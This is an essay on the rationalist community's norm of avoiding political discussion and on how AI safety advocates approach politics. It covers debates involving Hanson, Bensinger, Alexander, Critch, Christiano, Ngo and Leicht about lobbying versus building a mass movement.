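Evidence from the blog itself is less favourable to the defenders. For *Your Review* (2025), an anonymous reader collected about 1.8 million comments from Slate Star Codex and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, and scored them with a program trained to detect toxic language. Average toxicity was highest in October 2013, at around 4%. The reviewer linked that spike to neoreactionaries, members of an anti-democratic movement, who had come from outside the blog to comment on one post.

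But toxicity then fell throughout the life of the older blog, even as political argument grew. Comments per post and uses of "SJW" (short for "social justice warrior", a common insult in those arguments) both peaked in April 2016. Apart from the blog's earliest days, its most toxic discussion was about a technology entrepreneur who claimed to have reached spiritual enlightenment. A commenter using the entrepreneur's name fought with everyone. The program measures rudeness, not bad reasoning, and Alexander also banned people. The results suggest that a forum with firm rules can host a lot of political argument and stay polite, and that one determined person can ruin a discussion of almost any topic.

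### Pulling the rope sideways

Hanson, Yudkowsky's fellow blogger, gave a different reason to avoid the usual political arguments. In *Policy Tug-O-War* (May 2007), he asked readers to imagine every possible policy as a point in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. Public debate covers only a few of these dimensions, such as whether taxes should be higher or lower. He cited the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that one dimension explains 85% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. He thought this reflected how people form coalitions more than which policies matter.

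Hanson compared each familiar dispute to a tug-of-war. People who want to belong pick a side and pull, but he argued that anyone who wants better policy should pull the rope sideways, by proposing a change that neither team is pulling for or against. On taxes, for example, they could hold constant the overall rate and the share that the rich pay, and ask what the government should tax. They might ask whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income, or whether the government should tax leisure as well as labour.

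He gave a plainer example twelve years later in *To Oppose Polarization, Tug Sideways*. A commentator with no public position on the size of the military budget could argue for more navy and less army within the same total. The commentator would have to keep refusing to take a position on the total, or people would suspect a trick.

Hanson expected sideways pulls to work better because few people would resist them, and because few had considered them, so more improvements should be left to find. In the familiar disputes, one more person barely moves the rope and has little reason to think they know better than everyone else which way it should go.

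Hanson's doubt about which way to pull is a stronger argument than the small chance of changing the result, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people. The expected benefit of voting for the better side is $300 billion divided by ten million, or $30,000, so a tiny chance of changing the result is no reason to stay at home. But if a voter picks the better side with probability *p*, the expected benefit is (2*p* − 1) × $30,000, because wrong choices do as much harm as right ones do good. That is $3,000 at 55% and nothing at 50%. That doubt applies even more to arguing online, which usually changes fewer votes than voting does.

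Hanson admitted that sideways proposals attract less support and attention, and that loyalists will suspect anyone who makes them of secretly helping the other side. Some also face opposition. For example, moving money from the army to the navy would anger towns with army bases.

Some effective altruists once tested Hanson's metaphor with an actual rope. *Pulling the Rope Sideways* reports that a sideways pull had about the same effect as joining a team, and they joked that they should just pick a side. A commenter replied that the technique had worked well on a stuck car, which, unlike a team, doesn't adjust to resist the pull. The test was a joke, but Hanson's advice does depend on that difference, because a sideways pull is easy only while nobody has organised against it.

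### The "hard mode" exchange

Members argued about the slogan in 2014, after the blogger Miri Mogilevsky criticised it on Facebook. She thought the 2007 essay raised many good points, and reading it had greatly improved her opinion of the idea. But like most people outside LessWrong, she had first met the phrase in comment threads, where people used it to sneer at anyone who cared about politics, as though she were "an errant child". She thought people who didn't want to discuss politics could just say so.

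Mogilevsky also objected to singling politics out. Psychologists had recently split into camps over failed attempts to replicate well-known studies, with accusations of bullying and witch-hunts, though no political party was involved. The word "politics" was also so broad that it might cover her describing what it was like to be a woman at mostly male gatherings. Some of the men there worried that so few women came, and they could learn from her account.

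Her most important objection was to the essay's advice to apply rationality to politics individually, and to discuss rationality in political terms only if everyone present was already rational. Nobody meets that condition, she argued, which is why the site is called Less Wrong. Taken literally, the advice leaves people to think about politics without help from those best able to spot their mistakes. This is a strong reply to the argument about feedback, because if events seldom correct political errors, other people's criticism matters more.

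Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't meant problems that a local group can address itself, and that in many places "national politics as seen on TV" would have been more precise than "politics". He was suspicious of anyone who claimed that conventional national politics was the top priority to discuss, both because of Hanson's principle and because large communities are hard for one person to influence.

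Bensinger, who quoted all this in *Politics is hard mode*, didn't think it settled the matter, because local disputes can also split people into factions and be just as bad a place to learn. He also thought it was hard to ban politics fairly, because people often see the status quo as apolitical and objections to it as political. A member had recently posted anonymous accounts by women, some of whom had felt unsafe or been attacked. If a group bans such accounts as political, some women may conclude that they can't complain about how the group treats them. A critic replied that LessWrong had published the accounts and debated them at length, and that some readers had objected only to the political use the member made of them.

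Bensinger proposed replacing the slogan with "politics is hard mode", after the difficulty settings in video games. "Hard" is a matter of degree, and the word prompts people to ask for whom politics is hard. It is nearly a compliment to tell someone that they are playing on hard mode, whereas saying that their mind has been killed is an insult. The new phrase also encourages people to improve. Bensinger wasn't trying to get more politics onto the site, and suggested that members might say, "I'm worried I'm too low-level to participate in this discussion."

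Alexander doubted that anyone would ever say this. He thought most people who hear that something is hard mode respond "Bring it on!", and that the few modest enough to decline were the ones with some chance of doing well. Calling politics "hard mode" would make it sound like an exciting way to prove oneself, whereas "mind-killer" warns people that they may become unable to notice their own bad reasoning. One commenter replied that they regularly told people, "I don't know enough about this to have an opinion."

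Bensinger replied that anyone who talks politics in a group that calls it hard mode is claiming unusual skill, and has to behave well to avoid looking arrogant. Under "politics is the mind-killer", the same person claims only to be free of a defect, and it is rude to question that. He worried more that "boo politics" would alienate people who knew how to handle public relations and disputes within groups, and saw little danger of LessWrong growing too fond of politics. Alexander said this might be the crux of their disagreement and cited his page views as evidence that the site was "massively at risk". If LessWrong needed people who were good with groups, he would look for business managers, sports captains and people with non-profit experience before people who argue a lot about abortion. He conceded that Bensinger might be right about the slogan if Bensinger had seen it put people off.

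Neither Bensinger nor Alexander had tested how strangers react to either phrase. Bensinger seems right to object to saying "mind-killer" to other people. Alexander seems right that it is useful as a warning to oneself, and Bensinger accepted this when he called the phrase fine as a personal mantra. One commenter proposed "Politics makes for bad examples" instead, which is duller than either phrase but much closer to what Yudkowsky had advised in 2007.

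### From a forum to a movement

All of this supports rules for a place where people learn to reason. Such a place loses little by excluding a subject, because its members can discuss it elsewhere. Some people have drawn a broader conclusion. According to *EY “Politics is the Mind Killer” sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com*, the columnist Gene Healy quoted Yudkowsky to support the claim that "politics makes us worse", which is an argument against politics anywhere.

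Alexander made a more careful case for keeping a movement out of politics in *Beware Systemic Change* (2015), a response to critics who wanted effective altruists to fight unjust laws and capitalism as well as pay for medicine. A donor who pays to cure the sick faces almost no opposition, while one who campaigns for a higher minimum wage has to overcome other people. If some effective altruists gave $10 million to the Democrats and others gave $10 million to the Republicans, the donations would cancel out, and $20 million that could have bought medicine would be gone.

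An imaginary opponent in Alexander's essay objected that effective altruists mostly agree with one another, so their donations wouldn't cancel out. His other character answered that agreement doesn't make them right, and that clever, well-meaning people had once admired Stalin and eugenics. Friedrich Engels, for example, took a job he disliked to support Karl Marx, and so gave very effectively to a cause that led to mass murder. After reading the comments, Alexander added a note that he was no longer sure he agreed with this part of the essay.

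He remained more confident that politics would hurt recruitment. People who disagree about immigration can still buy malaria nets together, but a movement that takes positions on many issues will eventually offend almost everyone with at least one of them. He recalled that several people threatened to leave the movement after a recent effective altruism conference promised vegetarian food and then added meat at the last moment.

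Some of the arguments for keeping politics out of a forum apply to a movement better than others. The worry about recruits applies almost unchanged. Politics is a bad place to learn reasoning, but that is no objection to a movement sending in people who have already learned it elsewhere. A movement can also keep politics from crowding out other work more easily, by giving lobbying to one organisation and research to another, as the Reddit moderators gave politics its own thread. A group with staff and money may have influence even though a single reader does not. Hanson's principle is advice about *how* to change policy, so anyone who follows it is already taking part in politics.

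In 2015 Alexander counted AI risk among the causes without real opponents. He wrote that some people thought it silly but were happy to let others work on it. That was a fair description of donors paying for research, but it does not fit a law that makes AI companies delay or change their products, because the companies can lobby against it. By Alexander's distinction, anyone who wants such a law has to struggle against other people, even if they keep party politics off their forum.

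## The case that avoidance left the community unable to think about power

Passing a law on AI means overcoming its opponents, which takes some understanding of who has power and how they use it. Several critics, most of them rationalists or effective altruists themselves, argued that the avoidance norm had kept people from gaining that understanding. The fullest version of this argument is *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, which the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch posted on LessWrong in June 2021.

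Critch acknowledged that the 2007 essay doesn't tell anyone to be apolitical, and quoted Yudkowsky saying so, but he worried about its effects. It opens with the claim that people go funny in the head when they talk about politics. Readers who doubt that they are exceptions may stop thinking about politics to protect their judgement. They then never develop the habits needed to think and talk about it clearly, so they may get worse at it. Once enough people do this, the community starts to suit those who dislike politics or find it hard, and everyone else drifts away.

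Critch labelled this part of his post as observation plus speculation, and any of the steps in the argument could fail. For example, someone can avoid politics on a forum and practise it at work, and a community can be full of people who dislike politics because such people were drawn to it from the start.

### Readers who took the warning to heart

In March 2019 a LessWrong reader described how this process began for them, in an account Critch later cited. The reader considered the 2007 essay one of the community's most important pieces of writing, but thought it had been a bad influence on them personally. They had read that politics is a terrible subject for discussing rationality unless everyone involved is already rational. Since nobody is perfectly rational, they concluded that there was no point in discussing politics at all.

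The reader now had some influence over policy in at least one area, or expected to have it soon. They thought they would probably have reached this position earlier or taken it more seriously without the essay. They blamed their own careless reading more than they blamed Yudkowsky, and wondered whether other capable people had developed the same knee-jerk reaction.

One commenter agreed that the reader's conclusions were harmful but thought very few people had drawn them. Another thought that some people need to hear "talk less about politics" and others the opposite, and that many who do talk about politics should stop if they want to become more rational. Someone else argued that talking about policy matters little when the people talking have no influence over it. The reader replied that this was the problem, because they might have aimed to be more than a spectator.

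This account is good evidence that the slogan can put off someone who would have been useful, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The slogan may put off the wrong people. Another commenter observed that someone who hears that some people go crazy over politics tends to assume this means other people, and carries on shouting. Those who apply the warning to themselves are more likely to be modest and self-critical. In 2014 Scott Alexander defended the slogan partly because he thought a milder phrase would deter only the few people modest enough to have some chance of doing politics well. The 2019 reader's experience suggests that the stronger phrase deters them too.

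To show how well members knew *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, Critch borrowed the h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work. He found 32 LessWrong posts that cited the essay and had scores of at least 32. By mid-2026, the links listed beneath the essay gave an index of 45, and 15 of the top 45 posts were newer than Critch's post.

These figures measure how often people mention the essay, not how often they follow it. The 45 posts include thomblake's 2012 complaint about the norm, Rob Bensinger's proposal to say "hard mode" instead, and a 2022 post about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Critch's other evidence is more personal but more relevant. At least five people in the community whom he respected as intellectuals had told him that they found it difficult to think about subjects on which their friends or colleagues disagreed with them. That is a handicap in politics,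 but Critch didn't say that an essay had caused it in any of the five, and many people who have never heard of LessWrong have the same trouble.

### Whether a forum is the place to learn

In *Against premature abstraction of political issues* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong member, described one way the norm made members' political thinking worse. People on the site could discuss politics in general terms but were supposed to avoid particular disputes. Dai objected that finding the right general terms takes work, and that others can't help if they don't know which dispute prompted the work.

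The norm in effect encourages hidden agendas. Suppose a member thinks that the moderators treated a friend unfairly. Because the norm discourages discussing the case, the member writes a post about fairness in general, and perhaps chooses a definition under which the friend was obviously wronged. Readers who don't know about the friend can't see why the definition is so odd, or that it leaves out something important about the case. They point out that the argument is weak, but the member won't give it up, because the real reason for it is a strong feeling about the friend. Dai argued that everyone ends up frustrated, and that this can happen even if the member is right about the friend.

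Dai's example of a better process was a big argument in 2009 over whether some comments on LessWrong were offensive. Some members took offence and others said they were puzzled. Three other veteran members tried to explain what was going on before Dai did, and readers could test each explanation against the comments. Dai conceded that the argument had been a distraction and might have hurt the reputation of AI safety. But he thought it had taught members how people give and take offence, and had spared the community later quarrels.

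One commenter had seen premature abstraction in disputes between nearby rationalist, EA and AI safety organisations. For example, Alice decides that Bob disagrees with her because he doesn't understand some principle, so she writes a long post explaining it. The post is usually useful, but the principle usually wasn't what they disagreed about.

Most of the discussion was about Dai's proposal to relax the norm, with safeguards. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger strongly objected. He wanted a place where he could talk about existential risk without people associating him with political opinions he might not share. Dai agreed that this could be a dealbreaker for many people, perhaps even for him. But he argued that existential risk is inherently political and that the movement would come into conflict with other people's politics as it grew. He asked how that would work out well if its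 members were still politically naive by then, and said he really wanted to hear an answer.

Hubinger proposed learning about politics offline. Dai asked how much AI safety research would slow down if researchers could discuss it only in person. Hubinger thought it would slow down a good deal, but that politics was different because online political discussion nearly always turns into an effort to persuade. Another member replied that there is no principled way to separate political subjects from the rest, since astronomy was political in Rome in 1632 but not in Berkeley in 2019. This member doubted that a community could solve the alignment of advanced AI if it couldn't get the right answer to questions that its own culture treats as political.

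One person's experience in the thread gave Hubinger's worry about reputation some support. They had stopped mentioning LessWrong in real life, largely because of its political debates several years earlier. They had no particular problem with the debates, but thought a hostile outsider could find too much in them to single out.

Another commenter argued that people learn politics by doing it, so LessWrong members did not have to choose between discussing it on the site and knowing nothing about it. They could work for a party or a legislator for a few months, help in a national campaign, or attend debates held by different groups. Dai had already joined places where people practised politics. Few people there knew much about game theory or probability, he said, so he still wanted LessWrong members to help him work out why things had happened and whether they would happen again.

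The suggestion is a serious problem for the claim that avoiding politics on a forum leaves people without political skill. Nobody learns how to get a bill through a committee by commenting on a website. A rule against political posts removes one place to analyse politics, but people can still learn it in legislatures, parties and campaigns. This defence works only if a good number of members go to those places, and nobody in the thread showed that they did. Establishing whether enough had done so by the time governments took up AI requires evidence of what these people and organisations did.

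### Lying about eagles

Critch assumed that practice would make people better at politics. Two members had discussed a reason to doubt this in the thread under *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer*, where one remarked that treating arguments as soldiers is practically the definition of democracy. If people can change what the law allows by persuading others, they have good reason to support any argument that helps their side, even a bad one.

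This member imagined a crowd wondering whether some birds are an omen that Jupiter no longer wants heretics thrown to the lions. Someone who cares only about having true beliefs should point out that there isn't much evidence for omens, but someone who wants to save the heretics should smile, nod and add that eagles are well known to carry the most urgent omens.

The other member agreed that people trying to change society shouldn't antagonise their allies. But they feared that someone who begins by insincerely defending an ally's false claims may end up believing them, which is what it means to have one's mind killed. On this view, building a coalition itself damages people's judgement. If so, members who practised politics might become more effective and less honest with themselves.

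The exchange leaves out a third option, which is for the person in the crowd to say that throwing heretics to the lions is cruel, whatever the birds mean. A later commenter pointed this out, and another replied that honest arguments don't always work on an armed crowd. It would be useful to know how often real coalitions require lies like the one about the eagles, and how often they only require silence about disagreements that don't matter for the task. Silence seems much less dangerous to a person's reasoning, and a campaigner has to be able to tell the two demands apart. People can arguably learn to do this only through practice, though neither member had evidence either way.

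### Who joins and who stays

Finally, Critch argues that the community came to select for people who dislike politics. LessWrong's moderators partly intended this when they hid election posts in 2020, because they hoped to keep members who wanted to avoid politics.

But the members' temperament may have come before their avoidance of politics. In a comment on Critch's post, a member used Alexander's distinction between "mistake theory" and "conflict theory". Mistake theorists think that political disputes mostly come from errors that people can correct by talking. Conflict theorists think that the two sides want different things, so one has to beat the other. The commenter thought that rationalists and effective altruists strongly favoured mistake theory, and that both theories could be emotional defences. Someone who is bad at handling conflict may prefer to believe that good arguments can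 settle everything, and will therefore underestimate power.

If that is right, the slogan was popular because it suited people who already disliked conflict, and removing it would have changed little. Another commenter was surprised by the diagnosis, since the community's most famous thought experiment is about a huge imbalance of power. In it, a superhuman machine told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. People who tell this story think much more about a machine's power over everyone than about some people's power over others.

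Separating these explanations would require comparing the people who joined LessWrong with those who left, or with similar people who never read the essay. Critch and his commenters had no such data.

### The silence about whose values AI would serve

Critch's best evidence that the community neglected power is his account of a time when influential rationalists intentionally avoided discussing what would happen when many people or organisations wanted different things from powerful AI systems. He wrote that he sometimes did the same. This avoidance had little to do with the slogan. The rationalists feared that asking whose values AI would serve would lead governments and companies to compete over the answer, and might even lead to war. The Singularity Institute accounted for much of the public discussion of AI's future in those years, so it made sense to consider what its writings might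 cause.

Critch quoted a recent remark by Yudkowsky in a semi-private group. Yudkowsky recalled that before Elon Musk became involved, people working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) had a vague sense of common purpose. He called it "a fragile equilibrium" and said he'd had to fight for it whenever "some wise fool sniffed and said 'Friendly to who?'" ("Friendly AI" was his early name for superhuman AI that would be good for humanity.) Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and Yudkowsky held him partly responsible for ending the common purpose. Yudkowsky allowed that somebody weaker might have ended it anyway, and that it may never have had any chance of success.

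One commenter rejected this worry. It had been obvious before Musk, and even in 1995, that competition would matter, the commenter wrote, and trying to hide from it would lead to dangerous mistakes. Critch thought the worry might have been right, or that it might have been hubris for a small group to think itself so important. Either way, he argued, it no longer mattered by 2021, because the US and Chinese governments had already declared AI important and silence on LessWrong would not make OpenAI and DeepMind merge.

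Yudkowsky did have an answer to "Friendly to who?" in his 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which another commenter pointed to. It proposes that a superhuman AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. One of its stated aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over how the AI starts out, since nobody gains by seizing an AI that will serve everybody. But the proposal leaves political questions open. Someone has to decide how to combine the wishes of people who disagree, and whoever builds the AI has to choose this plan over one that serves only themselves.

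Critch also knew from experience why alignment researchers disliked the question. When he was a graduate student, from about 2010 to 2013, he would say that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and other students would ask who gets to decide how safe it should be. They almost always used the question to move the conversation away from the danger, and didn't suggest how people with different interests might deal with it together. Critch became resistant to anyone who raised it. By 2015 he had started to think that conflicts between people's interests would affect existential risk, even in the technical work, and when he said so he met the same resistance from others.

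Critch thought that a useful simplification had made this worse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute was by then called, centered its early technical agenda on aligning one agent (the AI system) with one principal (the person or group it is supposed to serve). Critch considered this a sensible start, since mathematicians learn to begin with the simplest nontrivial example. But outsiders were then dismissing the whole subject. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, for example, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Critch speculated that MIRI's friends had grown so used to defending the institute that they defended its simple example too, and treated talk of several principals as an attack.

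MIRI also had some positive influence. Critch credited Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* with helping people think about how groups get stuck in bad situations that no single member can change.

This history supports the charge that the community neglected conflict over AI, but the 2007 essay plays only a small part in it. Someone who keeps quiet about a conflict to avoid starting it *has* thought about power, at least enough to guess how governments and companies would react. Newer members may then have copied the silence without knowing the reason for it. Critch's evidence for that is that he found LessWrong readers harder to interest in the subject than morally conscious AI researchers outside the community. He admitted that those readers drew the opposite conclusion. More than one had told him privately that people so careful about reasoning would surely have noticed if the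 subject mattered.

### Thinking about conflict and taking part in it

Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, gave Critch's post its most detailed reply. He thought Critch had combined two activities. The first is thinking about how conflict works and how it affects everyone's chances of achieving shared goals. The second is thinking about who ought to have more power and acting to shift the balance. A researcher who studies how AI systems owned by rival companies could strike a bargain is doing the first, while a campaigner who tries to stop one of those companies from getting ahead is doing the second.

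Christiano thought that people who worked on alignment thought a lot about conflict but did little to shift the balance of power. For a rough comparison, he looked at the proceedings of NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, and guessed that less than 2% of the work concerned scenarios with several AIs, compared with 10–20% among rationalists and effective altruists. He counted game theory between AIs, alignment with several principals, ways of bargaining, and designs that would let one organisation reassure another about its AI. He added that the two communities were nearly as interested in AI governance as in technical alignment, and far more interested in governance than other AI researchers were.

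These are impressions. He didn't count anything on the community's side and said he wasn't sure of the number, though he would have been surprised if it were under 10%. But the gap is at least fivefold, so his point would hold even if he were off by a factor of two.

He said that he, at least, had chosen not to try to shift the balance of power. He preferred to look for changes that benefit everyone, above all by reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe that nobody wants. He also wanted to protect alignment as a separate project. He said people outside the community constantly pressed him to turn discussions of alignment into arguments about who should have power. In his experience, such arguments derailed the discussion perhaps ten times as often as talk about conflict in general did.

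Christiano said the slogan fits this picture because people mostly use it against those who start *doing* politics on LessWrong, and rarely against someone who merely predicts that other people's politics might destroy the world. He accepted that people who dislike doing something may also dislike talking about it, but said Critch hadn't shown that this had happened.

Critch agreed that rationalists thought about the future better than the average AI researcher, but said the relevant comparison was with the people who will shape it, whom he described as "the most skilled people who are going around shifting the balance of power". He thought the community fell short of these people and looked down on their skills.

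Critch also suggested how a reluctance to act could spread to thought. In his account, many people in the community fear being manipulated. The fear is partly healthy, because it draws them to careful reasoning, which makes them better at understanding power. But some of them see any attempt to shift power as manipulation, and react with fear or disgust. They begin to avoid asking which attempts would work, and eventually they avoid the whole subject. Critch wanted people to be less easily alarmed, but not to care less about rationality, and he even urged readers to work for Christiano. Christiano found the mechanism very plausible where people were arguing about who should have power, but a stretch as an explanation of how they thought about conflict in general.

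Christiano and Critch were answering different questions. Christiano seems to be right that rationalists didn't neglect a field of research, and other AI researchers are a fair comparison for judging that. To judge whether the community can win a political fight, it has to be compared with the lobbyists and officials it will meet, as Critch said. But nearly any group of researchers would lose to the world's most skilled political operators, with or without a norm against politics. To show that the norm did harm, Critch would have needed to compare the community with similar people who never had it, such as climate scientists or arms-control experts.

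Other commenters had simpler explanations for the neglect. One specialised in aligning a single system and left the politics to the governance researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, except when they asked for advice. Another thought the competitive world into which companies will release AI was as important a problem as alignment, but had "nothing intelligent to say" about it. A third observed that researchers in most fields start with two-party problems because these are easier than larger ones. None of these explanations depends on an aversion to politics, though an aversion could make each of them more attractive.

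One small test supported Critch. A member searched LessWrong for "confidence building measures", the diplomats' term for steps that rivals take to reassure each other before a crisis, such as agreeing on how to test new weapons. Of the five results, two were the member's own comments, two mentioned the term only in passing, and one summarised a paper on such measures for military AI. The search would have missed anyone who discussed the idea in other words, but a community worried about an AI arms race had hardly used the standard term.

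Commenters disagreed about whether "power" was a useful word. One advised Critch to write "bargaining dynamics" instead, because "power" may help to predict who wins but doesn't explain how. Another replied that a person has power because others obey, and they obey partly because the person has power, so a rumour alone can suddenly change whom many people obey. The first commenter thought that the economist Thomas Schelling had already explained such cases in his work on threats and coordination. Critch had accused the community of being unable to discuss power, but this was a good discussion of it, under a post that the community had voted up to 189 points.

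### Silence among effective altruists

*Politics is an EA blindspot*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2025, makes a similar complaint. It argues that effective altruists' habit of not taking any party's side in public does more harm than they realise. The writer gave the slogan a minor part, noting in a footnote that people in EA often say it as a joke, but thought it had added to "the community's general allergy to politics".

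The essay mainly argues that people draw conclusions from the movement's public silence about politics. Effective altruists discuss politics somewhat in private, but newcomers find almost nothing about it on the forum and conclude either that politics doesn't matter or that the movement is missing something obvious. Members tend to defer to senior figures, so if those figures say nothing in public, everyone assumes that politics isn't a priority. People who want to appear nonpartisan also have to censor themselves, which is awkward in a movement that values stating one's beliefs openly.

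The silence affects research. Few donors will pay for work that must take the political situation into account, partly because US law bars ordinary charities from supporting or opposing candidates. In the writer's view, most organisations do almost no political analysis, and those that do some keep it to themselves, so nobody else can build on it or correct it. The writer thought some people were therefore still planning as if the US government worked roughly as it had under Joe Biden, only with Republican policies.

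The essay's main example is foreign aid. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting effort that Musk led for President Trump, made deep cuts to US aid. The writer called this probably the decade's biggest event in global health, one of effective altruism's main causes, and said it came as "a total surprise to most" people in the movement.

Readers asked whether anyone could have foreseen or stopped the DOGE cuts to foreign aid. The writer admitted to not having predicted them, but had come fairly close. In about September 2024, after an hour or two of research, the writer had estimated that foreign aid would receive about $16 billion more over four years if Kamala Harris won the presidency and kept spending at Biden's level than if Trump won and returned to his earlier spending. That an amateur could find a large political risk to the movement's best-known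 cause so quickly suggests that more people could have found it if they had looked.

What they could have done about it is less clear. One commenter doubted that friendlier members of Congress would have blocked the cuts, and wondered whether a friendship with Musk would have been more useful than politics. Another thought that the movement could not have defeated Trump in the election even with its full effort, and that trying would have antagonised him. The writer suggested that charities could at least have made contingency plans, which might have preserved more of PEPFAR, the US programme that pays for HIV treatment abroad. This is the essay's most convincing answer, because people can prepare for a political event they can't prevent, and can do so without taking a side.

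The comments also contain evidence against the idea that effective altruists ignored politics. One commenter pointed out that the movement's leading funder had been among the ten largest donors in the 2024 US elections. Another thought many effective altruists were working on politics but didn't write about it on the forum because the movement's name had become toxic in many circles. The writer replied that those in government mostly had civil-service jobs, and that only a few worked directly on elections. Both sides could be right if a few donors and specialists were very active while most members knew little about what they did. Such a gap would fit the essay's complaint about a lack of public knowledge.

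The writer thought that most members should stay neutral in public, but that some should analyse politics openly, naming the politicians they mean and spelling out how politics affects the causes they care about. The writer also wanted forums and conferences to state that they restrict or discourage partisan talk, so that nobody would take the silence to mean that politics is unimportant.

### Richard Ngo's call for sociopolitical thinking

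Shortly before the 2024 US election, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, told an audience of effective altruists in Boston that people in AI safety should understand society at a larger scale than the next election. He said the movement had needed people who could think of strange ideas in its early years, and later people who could start organisations. Little is lost if a start-up fails, he argued, but the movement had become large enough to influence governments, and someone who gets AI regulation wrong can do enormous harm. He therefore asked for "high-quality sociopolitical thinking", by which he meant historically informed work on the forces that will shape the next few decades. He complained that effective altruists thought hard about the long-term future but treated the next 20 years of politics as less relevant.

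In *Twitter thread on politics of AI safety*, Ngo gave an example of what people might notice if they thought about power. People inside an institution may privately stop believing its official position but still condemn anyone who contradicts it, because they fear being condemned themselves. Political scientists call this preference falsification. Ngo worried that it had already locked in Washington's hostility to China, which could persist even if most officials changed their minds. He also expected shocking advances in AI to break such a consensus from time to time, and wanted people to have sensible proposals ready that both parties could support and that would survive the scramble for power that followed. He didn't know how to achieve that, but thought it would depend partly on whether AI tools help or hurt. For example, a truth-seeking AI could help people break a false consensus, but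 central control of the AI systems governments use could make one easier to maintain.

Critch wanted people to stop avoiding the subject, while Ngo wanted them to become good at it, which is harder to do and to check. Ngo's own attempt in Boston drew useful corrections. He had argued that the US economy had grown much faster than the European Union's, mainly because the US regulates less. A commenter replied that between 2000 and 2022 the US economy grew by about 55% and the EU's by 35%, but the US population grew by about 20% and the EU's by 5%. Had the US population grown at the EU's rate, with output per person unchanged, the US economy would have grown by 1.55 ÷ 1.20 × 1.05 − 1, or about 36%. This removes nearly all of the gap and most of the need to explain it by regulation.

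As an example of a well-meaning movement doing harm, Ngo had also accused environmentalists of causing climate change by blocking nuclear power. One commenter, who was publicly critical of environmentalism and agreed with the underlying point, found the example so extreme that it was hard to take seriously. The commenter said it would lose much of the audience and had little to do with the talk's main argument. Ngo thought it was sometimes worth losing some listeners to reach others more deeply, but conceded that putting so much environmentalism into a talk about AI had probably been "a bit of an own goal". In 2007, Yudkowsky had given much the same advice as the commenter.

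## Expert lobbying or a mass movement: two plans for AI safety politics

Most people who now want laws to prevent an AI catastrophe think they need to engage in politics to get them, but they disagree about how. Expert lobbyists rely on research, private meetings and credibility with officials. Advocates of a mass movement want to press those officials through voters, protests and alliances with large groups such as trade unions and churches.

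### Leicht's case against building a movement

In September 2025 Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. Leicht is a fellow at Carnegie, an American foreign-policy think tank, and writes about the politics of AI. He thought the AI safety field had two assets that building a movement would endanger. Much of the public already favoured regulating AI, although nobody had organised these supporters, and officials respected the field's experts.

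His example of the first asset was a recent fight in Congress over a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn took up the public's opposition, and 99 senators voted to remove the proposal. Leicht thought this worked because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If AI safety groups had already been recruiting on the populist right, supporters of the moratorium could have called the opposition astroturf, meaning a paid campaign that imitates a spontaneous one. A legislator who hears from 5,000 opponents of AI cares less about their votes than about what they suggest other voters think, and they suggest much less if someone recruited them.

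Opponents later made this accusation. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, described a wave of Twitter accounts claiming that warnings about AI were a paid influence campaign. He argued that industry insiders and political groups were spreading this claim, though he agreed that well-funded groups were trying hard to publicise AI risk. This partly supports Leicht. But the wave followed one researcher's resignation, and its targets included former employees of AI companies, so opponents will probably make the accusation whether or not anyone builds a movement.

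Leicht's own alternative is also open to the charge of astroturfing. He preferred groups that each speak for one constituency, such as workers or artists, and his model was Encode, a youth group that has worked on legislation about child sexual abuse material. He saw it as an advantage that people wouldn't identify such groups mainly with AI safety. But if AI safety donors pay for them, an opponent who discovers the donations has a better case for calling them astroturf than they would have against a movement that is open about its purpose.

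Leicht thinks the experts would lose credibility because outsiders would blame them for whatever protesters did. Research on environmental protest suggests that a "radical flank", the more extreme wing of a movement, can help its moderates. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, gave an example in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Insulate Britain blocked major roads, which the public disliked, but home insulation got far more attention and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht responds that this works only if people can tell the moderates from the radicals. AI safety groups often share donors, and few outsiders know the field well enough to see the difference.

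He also doubted that a movement could keep asking for the right things. Supporters measure success by a simple demand and may treat any change to it as betrayal, while experts keep changing their minds about which rules would reduce the danger. A movement formed around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now be demanding something unworkable. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people die. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so supporters of an AI safety movement have little reason to follow the experts when they change the demand.

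A movement would also attract people who care more about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. Leicht expected these concerns to dominate because they are easier to campaign on. He pointed to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united voters with many different motives behind one policy but couldn't unite them behind another afterwards. That example is weaker now, because Nigel Farage, one of the campaign's leaders, has since built another party, Reform UK, largely around immigration. Populist movements can evidently change their demands, but Leicht's argument requires only that they won't do so on the advice of AI experts.

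### A rule against second causes

Another way to protect the field's credibility is for its advocates to say less about other political issues. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, written by a LessWrong member in mid-2026, makes this case and opens with an analogy. An astronomer finds that an asteroid has an even chance of striking Earth in 2035. She gives television interviews, warns Congress and sets up an institute, but she also tweets constantly about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people will wonder how real the threat is if she has attention to spare, and will start to treat the asteroid as one more political cause.

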